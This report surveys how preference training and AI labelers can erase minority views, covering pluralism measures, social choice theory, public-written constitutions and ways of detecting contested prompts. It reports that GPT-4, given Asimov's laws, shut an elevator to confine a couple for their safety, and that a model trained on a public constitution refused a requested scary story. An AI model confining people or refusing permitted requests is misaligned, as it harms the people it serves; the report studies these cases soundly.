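Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of views that the public finds acceptable, the assistant presents all the reasonable answers. B is erased if the response omits it. Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage, the share of people's views that appear in the response, and validity, the share of views in the response that people actually hold. Without validity, an assistant could improve its score by listing many views, whether or not anyone holds them. If people hold four views and the response lists five, including three of those four, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%.

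Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of support in a poll. At a threshold of 20%, B qualifies because 27.5% prefer it. If nobody outside M preferred B, its support would be 10.5% and it would not qualify. A threshold set too low creates the opposite problem, false balance. Presenting the range of reasonable answers also changes what a preference pair should contain, because a labeler choosing between two one-sided answers cannot reward a response that covers the range.

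Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the perspective. It erases M's view if a user who asks for that view gets the majority's instead, or gets a caricature of M's, as the identity prompts often produced. Wu and Bodhwani ask whether steering moves the assistant closer to the group's real answers, and not merely away from its default. Suppose M splits 70–30 in favor of B, and the assistant never gives B by default but always gives it when asked to speak for M. Steering then cuts the assistant's distance from M's real split from 70 points to 30, but its answers for M leave out the members who prefer A. Steering also requires minority users to ask for their group's answer, because the default is already the majority's.

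Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. B should then appear in 27.5% of responses, and any shortfall counts as erasure. Sorensen and colleagues found that models were usually further from national survey answers after alignment training than before. For Gemma 7B and US answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. This aim suits a simulated opinion poll but poorly suits advice, because each user gets one random draw, and popular harmful views would appear more often than unpopular ones.

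The aims can conflict. An AI labeler that always prefers a balanced answer serves Overton pluralism, but it makes the assistant less representative of a population that mostly takes sides. For the care-home question, it is probably best to present the range of views by default and let the woman ask for a religious perspective. Little research has tested whether each group would recognize its own views in such a range. Wu and Bodhwani found no study that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism within subgroups. The nearest evidence is indirect. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked 613 people from varied backgrounds about values that GPT-4 had listed as relevant to everyday situations, and found no significant differences between groups in how far they agreed. But people who agree that honesty matters can still disagree about when it outweighs kindness.

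### No neutral way to combine preferences

A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to combine people's preferences. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to do this, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to choose a method deliberately. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
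| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices, so A beats B 12–11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head: A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10 and C beats A 15–8. These results form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins. The three methods therefore produce three different winners from the same rankings.

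Developers often use the Borda count without knowing it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited labels and no restrictions on its scores ranks answers by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. When the scores fit best, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and answers with higher scores have higher predicted rates. With the 23 people above and equally frequent comparisons, C would score highest. This ranking favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate, which can spare a minority an answer it detests but can also reward blandness.

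If the developer first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, the method becomes the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins and here produces a three-way tie. The Borda result also depends on which answers the developer generated. For example, the developer could add a near-copy of B that everyone ranks next to the original, with 12 people preferring the original and 11 the copy. Each person's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it, so B would then beat C by 36 to 35.

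The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can avoid every such oddity when there are three or more options. He required a method to handle any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two. A method can meet all four requirements only by copying one person's ranking and ignoring everyone else's. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which use numerical scores.

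But numerical ratings also leave open how much weight to give the least satisfied people. Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap describes a family of formulas that set this weight with an adjustable number, α. At α = 0 the formula takes the average rating, and as α rises it gives more weight to the least satisfied, until only the worst-off person counts. Suppose the majority rates A at 8 and B at 5, while M rates A at 2 and B at 7. The average favors A by 7.1 to 5.3, but B overtakes A when α reaches about 2.3. If only the worst-off person counts, B wins by 5 to 2.

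*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Baum's argument that such rules are necessarily moral choices by the designer. It also mentions that an objective can avoid part of the problem by leaving some options unranked. In preference training, that could mean withholding the label on a contested pair. Some rules are still better than others, since hardly anyone would defend ignoring a unanimous preference. The argument also applies to a single AI labeler, which resembles Arrow's dictator because its ranking decides the outcome whatever the users prefer.

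### Majority rule or a personal assistant

There are good arguments for majority rule. It counts every person's label equally, and nobody has to decide which groups deserve special treatment. To help M by making the reward model score B higher on the contested pairs, a developer would have to count each of M's labels 8.5 times, and 72.5% of users would then get the answer they like less. Some rules must also be the same for everyone, such as when an assistant refuses to help build a weapon. Gârbacea also acknowledges the argument that shared behavior lets outsiders audit an assistant and hold its developer to account.

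But under a majority vote, M loses on every contested pair. In a democracy, coalitions shift and rights limit what the winners may do, but a vote among labelers has neither safeguard unless the developer adds it. Most labelers may also prefer something that most users don't, and when the text is offensive, the majority may consist of people it can't hurt. A vote makes most sense when one decision binds everybody, whereas an assistant can give two families different advice about a widowed father.

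Gârbacea concludes that assistants should learn each user's preferences. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on the aggregate favors directness, while personalized assistants could satisfy both groups. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language tasks. These gains support adapting style more than adapting answers to moral questions. Gârbacea responds to the objection that separate models for everyone would cost too much by arguing that developers can store a small set of adjustments per user, and that existing software can serve thousands of these sets on one chip.

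Other objections are harder to answer. An assistant that knows a user's values can manipulate that user, and one that always agrees can shut out other views. It may also infer someone's religion or health from harmless-looking preferences. Gârbacea responds that aggregation also affects opinion, citing a study that found a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of language models. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", with common rules on safety and accuracy and deliberate exposure to different views.

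Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to a group deciding where to have dinner. If tastes differ enough, people can go to different restaurants. They warn that this may divide people unnecessarily and isn't always possible, for example when a government needs one system for all its citizens. Personalization also needs a default. When a member of M first opens the assistant, it has no information about them, so the answer to a contested prompt depends on labels from other people or an AI.

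## Letting the public write the labeler's principles

AI labelers usually follow written principles, like the sixteen that Bai and colleagues chose for Constitutional AI. If users chose the principles instead, members of group M would have some influence over the default answer to a contested prompt. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public involvement in AI, ran the first full trial of this idea. About a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting set.

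### From statements to instructions

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race, because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The filter improved the data, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI without following news about it.

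The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

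Polis then placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and divided them into two clusters. One contained roughly two-thirds of the participants and the other roughly one-third. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one cluster by the share who agreed in the other. This score, called group-aware consensus, is 0.72 for a statement with 90% agreement in one cluster and 80% in the other.

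That statement would have narrowly missed the cutoff of 0.723. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, so the cutoff doesn't reflect any view of how much agreement a principle needs. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles, which an AI labeler then applied as in Constitutional AI.

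About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. The disability principle combines three participants' statements, which shows that a minority's concern can become a principle when other people share it. But none of the 75 public principles mentions non-Western cultures or marginalized communities, though the researchers' example statements covered both. One asked for respect for non-Western perspectives, and another asked the AI to prioritize the needs of marginalized communities. Anthropic's constitution also had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures.

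### How a consensus rule can drop a minority's principle

The scoring rule gives each cluster something close to a veto, to stop a large cluster from outvoting a small one. This makes it stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. M can block a principle it dislikes, but it can't get its own principle adopted this way.

Suppose M (15% of users) and the majority both vote on three statements, and Polis happens to put the two groups in separate clusters.

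| Statement | Majority who agree | M who agree | All users who agree | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI should be friendly | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Kept |
| The AI should put the user's health and career before family duties | 90% | 40% | 82.5% | 0.36 | Dropped |
| The AI should take religious duties to family seriously | 60% | 95% | 65% | 0.57 | Dropped |

The rule protects M from the second statement, despite its broad support. But it also drops the third, which M cares about most and which would have won a simple majority vote. Even with every member of M in favor, it would need support from 72.3% of the majority. The votes don't record how strongly people feel, so mild objections from the majority can defeat something that M considers essential.

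With both statements gone, no principle covers family duty, and the labeler has to judge the question about the widowed father by the remaining principles. One of the real public principles favors the response "most likely to promote good mental health", which could easily lead a labeler to the majority's answer. Similarly, participants in the trial considered one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the clusters didn't agree on them, so the labeler had to settle that conflict without instructions from the public.

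M also needs its own cluster to have a veto. If M and the majority form separate clusters, a principle accepted by 98% of the majority and 45% of M scores 0.44 and fails. But if M's members are spread evenly across two clusters, 90% of each cluster agrees, and the principle passes with 0.81. Polis's map keeps only the two dimensions along which votes vary most, so a small group that differs on a few statements can easily be split up. Adding clusters doesn't solve this by itself, because each one lowers the score. A statement that 90% of every cluster supports scores 0.73 with three clusters and 0.66 with four.

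Huang and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to keep every statement and use those with higher scores more often in training. The labeler would then see M's statement about religious duties more often than the statement that opposes it. But the labeler in Constitutional AI sees one principle at a time, drawn at random. If all 75 principles are equally likely to be drawn, each guides about 1.3% of the labels, so the labeler would usually judge a pair about the widowed father by a principle about something else. A minority's principle therefore needs to be matched with the prompts it concerns, which the trial didn't do. Anthropic says in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its blog post about the project, that using the same prompts for both constitutions was probably a mistake, since some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

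Researchers can also choose principles in proportion to the number of people who hold them. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, started from what participants in PRISM had written about how AI should behave. A language model split these texts into separate principles, the researchers grouped similar ones with a method designed to keep different sets of values represented, and the model summarized each group. The researchers then ranked the summaries by closeness to the center of all the views, as a rough substitute for consensus, and kept the top ones. This last step could discard the unusual principles that the grouping had preserved. The resulting constitution also included principles drawn from labelers' stated reasons. Survey participants preferred it to one inferred from preference labels alone, but Bell and colleagues didn't compare it with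 principles chosen by vote.

A constitution can also record a disagreement. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, where underdetermined means that the answer depends on where and how the system is used. A contested provision would include both the majority's wording and the minority's, with equal standing. To be recorded this way, a disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, concern values instead of facts, and belong to an identifiable constituency. M's statement about religious duties might well meet these conditions. People like the majority members who prefer answer B would have more trouble meeting the constituency condition, because they share no common trait.

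An AI labeler would still need to know which wording to apply to a given pair. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the developer, who could present several views, make the majority's wording the default while keeping the minority's available, or refer the matter to a person. They have tested the process only in a simulation, where the constitution remained stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding body. This is evidence that the process can resist sabotage, but we still don't know whether a minority's wording would change any labels.

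Groups that keep losing these votes could write their own constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* is a prototype that lets any group adapt the process to an open-source model. The group doesn't need outsiders to agree, but the default assistant that everyone else uses doesn't change.

### Effects on the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained one small model with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two performed almost identically on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the model trained with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which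 fits the emphasis of the public's principles. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

The researchers also compared how the models and Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal" answered opinion polls. The public's model was less representative of every political group, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think the principles about impartiality made it decline to give an opinion more often. People can hold firm political views and still want an assistant to keep out of politics, so the model may have done what the public wanted. But the result shows that principles from a representative sample don't necessarily produce answers that resemble the sample's.

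The results provide very little evidence about minorities. Huang and colleagues didn't break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few participants spoke for everyone like them. They also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles. Their evidence shows that public input can change a model's behavior, but not that it makes the model's answers reflect a minority's preferences.

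### Starting with examples

Participants in the Anthropic trial voted on abstract rules without seeing how a model might apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behavior and asking them to judge particular cases. Two other projects started from examples.

In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked with four groups that have a history of marginalization in the United States. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups with 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each session included members of only one group, so participants didn't have to persuade a majority from outside their group.

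Experts on hateful speech first listed themes that mattered to each group, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. A language model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers selected ambiguous ones, because obvious abuse would have prompted little discussion. Participants rated the chatbot's behavior on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings before discussing the examples for 90 minutes. The researchers turned the discussions into rules, which experts on the communities then reviewed.

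This process can reveal objections that a yes-or-no vote would miss, and the examples give some idea of what participants meant by a rule. But nine to twelve people can't show how common a view is within a group as large as African Americans. The project also focused on harmful speech about the groups, so its examples wouldn't cover the widowed father. Bergman and colleagues compared the resulting rules with three sets written by developers, but didn't use the new rules to train a model. So STELA is better evidence about how to find neglected principles than about the labels those principles would produce.

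OpenAI had a much larger group judge example answers to review its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree.

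OpenAI compared these choices with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document. Its rankings matched participants' choices about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is a pooled figure, like the one in M's case, so agreement with some groups could be much lower.

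Researchers and a reasoning model then drafted changes to reduce the gaps, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, lists three outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a general audience on any topic. Participants substantially supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed that decision.

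There is a case for these refusals, since participants judged answers one at a time and didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people received targeted propaganda. But the refusals show that the public could only advise OpenAI. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements among participants for future research, so the process wasn't designed to carry a minority's view into the Model Spec. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten earlier participation projects funded by OpenAI and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

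### Who decides what a principle means

Even a principle that nearly everyone supports can produce labels that erase a minority's preference. Suppose 95% of both the majority and M agree that the AI should choose the most respectful response. The principle scores 0.90 and passes easily. But for the majority, respect mostly means supporting a woman's right to run her own life, while for M it mostly means honoring her father. If the two groups split over contested pairs as before, a labeler that always chooses A still matches M's preference only 30% of the time.

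Selecting principles by consensus probably makes this worse. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that vague laws are easier to pass because each legislator can read them in a way that suits them. The public constitution includes one principle to choose the "most worthwhile" response and another to choose the "most acceptable" one. Few voters would object to either, but they give a labeler almost no guidance on a contested prompt.

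Clearer principles may also have effects that voters did not intend. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Huang and colleagues link the refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." Some voters may have wanted the model to refuse such requests, but others may only have meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten people who haven't asked to be scared.

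Another public principle borrows from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 Asimov's laws and the role of an elevator operator during a deadly epidemic. It decided to shut the doors and keep a couple inside for their own safety. Someone who voted for the principle because they wanted the AI to prevent suicides might be appalled by that decision.

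He and colleagues also measured how much the choice of labeler matters. They turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules and had five open-weight models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equality and protection against discrimination, which closely resembles one of the public's principles, this happened in more than 85% of them.

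These percentages make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a single dissenting model out of five counts as disagreement. If each model independently gave the less common verdict 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree on about half the conversations. For the equality rule, the corresponding rate is about 32%, which is still high. Some of the disagreement may be over whether a rule about equality applies to an ordinary conversation at all. Telling all the models to read a rule narrowly, or broadly, generally made them more consistent. But this can't show which reading the public wanted, and the models could agree on one that most voters would reject.

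*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's survey, provides the closest test against the people who supplied the criteria. It collected about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and researchers supplied others, and participants rated how much each one mattered. The researchers kept a full version of the set, including criteria that conflict, and made a short version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

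One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version included requests to explain the Islamic context and to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the short version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

For the test, 685 of the original participants returned to rank new answers to prompts they had seen before, and the researchers scored the same answers by the criteria. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, and 297 new participants did so about as often. The scores agreed better with the crowd's average ranking, matching the order of 75% of pairs with the full criteria and 76% with the short ones. The answers were rewrites of a single popular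 answer, so many comparisons were probably close. The short version's similar result doesn't show that dropping the other criteria was harmless, because that result also measures agreement with an average.

Hitzig and colleagues compared the scores with people's preferred answers, but didn't ask people which answer best met a criterion they had written. So a mismatch could mean that a criterion was missing, had the wrong weight or was misunderstood. Criteria written for a single prompt are also easier to apply than "most respectful" is across every subject.

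Other work has also left the interpretation to a model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used the 75 public principles to evaluate newly trained assistants. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the assistants' answers. An assistant that did well had satisfied GPT-5.2's interpretation of the principles, which may differ from the voters'. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained with a constitution follows specific principles in it.

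None of these studies asked the people who chose a principle to apply it to the same preference pairs as the AI labeler, so the assumption that representative principles yield representative labels remains untested. A developer could test it before training by asking voters which answer the relevant principle favors in each of a sample of contested pairs, then comparing each group's choices with the labeler's. If M's members read "respectful" differently from the labeler, the developer could still rewrite the principle or have people label those pairs.

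## Sorting prompts into objective and contested

The most common rule is to give objective prompts to the AI labeler and contested ones to people. Constitutional AI did almost the opposite, using AI labels for harmlessness, which people often dispute, and human labels for helpfulness. Two studies offer some support for the rule. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with three people who had rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other on whether an answer did what the task required, which a rater can check. It was only 58% as high on whether the language was acceptable and 66% as high on whether the answer contained made-up claims. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments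 on moral dilemmas when most people agreed, but missed the range of views when people were divided.

These results also suggest that sorting will be difficult. The models and people in the Indian study rated the same answers throughout, so the difference came from the criterion rather than the topic. Many developers would have classed made-up claims as objective. And a developer who sent every moral dilemma to people would pay for human labels on many that hardly anyone disputes.

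### What labelers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that record each person's judgment. In MultiPref, the dataset Jha analyzed, the four people who labeled each pair also said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

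Researchers called a pair of answers diverging if people preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had someone who significantly preferred it. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it never saw them.

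The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes. A pair can have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Plain lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
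| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A mistake that one person notices and another misses | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety | How to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
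| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |

Length, format and unclear requests account for more disagreements than anything resembling a moral dispute. The list of causes has no category specifically for disagreements about values, and the closest categories concern refusals. Refusals were much more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a collection designed to test harmlessness, so the mix of causes depends heavily on what users ask. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another when they assigned causes.

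A sorter that flags disagreement will therefore pick out many pairs like the necklace question, which need a length setting rather than human labels. A developer who reads "39% diverging" as "39% contested on values" would collect far too many human labels and might still miss the few pairs that matter most to group M.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also measured how reward models score such pairs. They trained one on the majority's rating of each HelpSteer2 answer on the five-point scale. On new pairs where people agreed, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was almost as large, at 1.34 points, on pairs where people significantly preferred opposite answers, though it fell to 0.86 where most people saw a tie.

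Training on every person's label instead of the majority's did not solve this. In the group M example, split votes narrowed the reward gap, but only because the reward model saw many labels for the same kind of pair. On a new pair, it can narrow the gap only if it has learned which features divide people. In MultiPref, training on all the labels cut the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence from 79% to 67% even on pairs where people agreed. The model became less confident overall but no better at identifying disputed pairs.

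The researchers measured that ability with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen pair on which people strongly diverged as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. When Zhang and colleagues treated a small reward gap as a sign of division, their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

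They then trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number for each answer. One version predicts an average and a variance, so an answer that some people love and others hate should have a large variance. A pair counts as divisive if the averages are close together and the variances are large. Another version predicts the probability that a person would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5 to measure disagreement. The best AUROC for detecting divisive pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than the Bradley–Terry models on both. The new models were about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at predicting which answer people preferred.

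An AUROC of 0.65 is still low for a sorter. If the scores for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of the same width, catching 80% of the divisive pairs means also flagging about 62% of the pairs people agree on. The most extreme scores may be more useful. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 that looked most divisive. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear requests.

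In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary pairwise labels can't determine how large the reward variances are, because doubling every average reward and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per answer solve this problem, one for whether the answer clears a low quality bar and one for whether it clears a high one. For models trained on MultiPref, the extra labels raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73% to as much as 82%. But those labels came from other AI models, and the main tests measured accuracy and calibration, not whether the variances identified disputed pairs.

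### Ways of finding contested prompts

The simplest way to sort prompts is to check them against a list of contested topics such as politics, religion and sex. The list needs no labels, and anyone can inspect it, but it can miss disputes that look like questions of fact. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so people can reasonably give either year. A developer can't know how much a topic list misses without measuring disagreement on prompts outside it.

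Measuring disagreement directly means collecting several human labels for each pair. Suppose four random users label 1,000 pairs from the example of group M, of which 200 are contested. On contested pairs, 27.5% of users prefer answer B, so the four will disagree 72% of the time. On the other 800, suppose each user has a 10% chance of picking the worse answer. The four will then disagree on 34% of those. A sorter that flags every disagreement finds 144 contested pairs but also flags 275 uncontested ones. If it flags only two-against-two splits, it flags just 39 uncontested pairs but finds only 48 of the 200 contested ones.

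Four labels per pair also cost more than having one person label everything, so this method makes most sense on a sample, for testing or training a cheaper sorter. Even when no one makes a careless mistake, a split vote may not reflect a dispute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labelers have no stable preference to report. Others may think both answers are fine and pick one because the form requires a choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. The usual method selects the AI judge that agrees most with forced choices. In their study of toxicity ratings, that judge performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

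Chua and colleagues similarly asked people whether each answer was acceptable. For each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged three answers. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, so training on a single winner would discard answers with majority support. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted answers and doesn't measure how contested the prompts were.

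Asking about acceptability could still help a developer decide which disagreements matter. If M's members prefer B but also accept A, they lose little when the AI labeler chooses A, but they lose much more if they find A unacceptable. The method needs new human judgments of every answer. Chua and colleagues also chose prompts likely to divide people, so we don't know how well the method would separate contested prompts from objective ones.

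A model can be trained to predict disagreement, and only its training examples need labels from several people. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) built such a model for arguments about controversial subjects. Four people with Western backgrounds had marked which values lay behind each argument. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One reader might link this to equal opportunity, and another to achievement and security. Using eight common values, the researchers trained the model to predict when the four would disagree. It found 76% of the disputed cases, and 84% of the cases it flagged were disputed. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

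About half the test cases appear to have been disputed, because flagging cases at random was right 53% of the time. If only a fifth were disputed, as in the example of group M, and a model had the same detection rates, only slightly more than half the cases it flagged would be disputed. The tested model also did worst on the values that people disputed most. The labelers were deciding which value an argument expressed, not which answer they preferred.

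Disagreement over preferences seems harder to predict. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, researchers trained small models on people's labels and compared predicted with actual disagreement. The best correlation (0 is no relationship, 1 is perfect) was 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for HelpSteer2's preferences. Larger language models, simply asked to estimate the share of people on each side, reached at most 0.23 on HelpSteer2. Asking for a percentage nearly always worked better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers.

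A developer can also run several AI judges and send people the pairs on which the judges disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* supports this for classifying political texts. Disagreement among 13 models, measured from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (an even split), averaged 0.075 when three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were divided. An 11–2 vote among the models gives 0.26. In one task, clearer instructions raised agreement among the coders from 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Clarifying the question may therefore resolve some apparent disputes, but it won't settle disagreements about values, such as what a daughter owes her father.

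### Objective prompts with wrong labels

Sorting prompts perfectly would not make the AI labeler correct on the objective ones. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used ChatGPT to label answers and had people check 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, ChatGPT was right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48%, about chance, on multiple-choice questions. It did worst where correctness was easiest to define, because it tended to favor detail and style over a correct answer.

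After training on these labels, the assistant won more comparisons, but the share of its answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, a loss of 11 answers on 240 test prompts. The researchers then had the labeler check final answers against known ones before comparing the reasoning. The labeler's accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. With this change and extra training on harmful prompts, satisfaction ended 2.08 points above its starting level, a gain of five answers.

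Those accuracy figures are out of date, since language models can now solve competition-level mathematics. Developers can also do without preference labels for problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the reward directly by comparing the assistant's final answer with a known one or running its code through tests. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models this way. AI labelers are therefore no longer necessary for the clearest objective prompts. They are more useful for explanations, summaries and advice, which a program can't easily check and on which people may or may not disagree.

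### Disputes that language models miss

Language models often sort the prompts as well, and they can overlook disputes that don't show up in their own answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may make this worse. In the study that compared predicted with actual disagreement, RLVR models estimated the human split more accurately than conventional models in only 18% of comparisons on items where people strongly disagreed. The researchers read 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the RLVR model's estimate assumed that everyone would apply the labeling instructions the same way, while the conventional model's estimate took people's different backgrounds into account.

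*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with international surveys and found that the models' judgments varied less, especially on sexuality and family. A sorter might therefore miss M's view of the widowed father. If it predicts little disagreement over family duty, it will pass the question to the AI labeler as uncontested.

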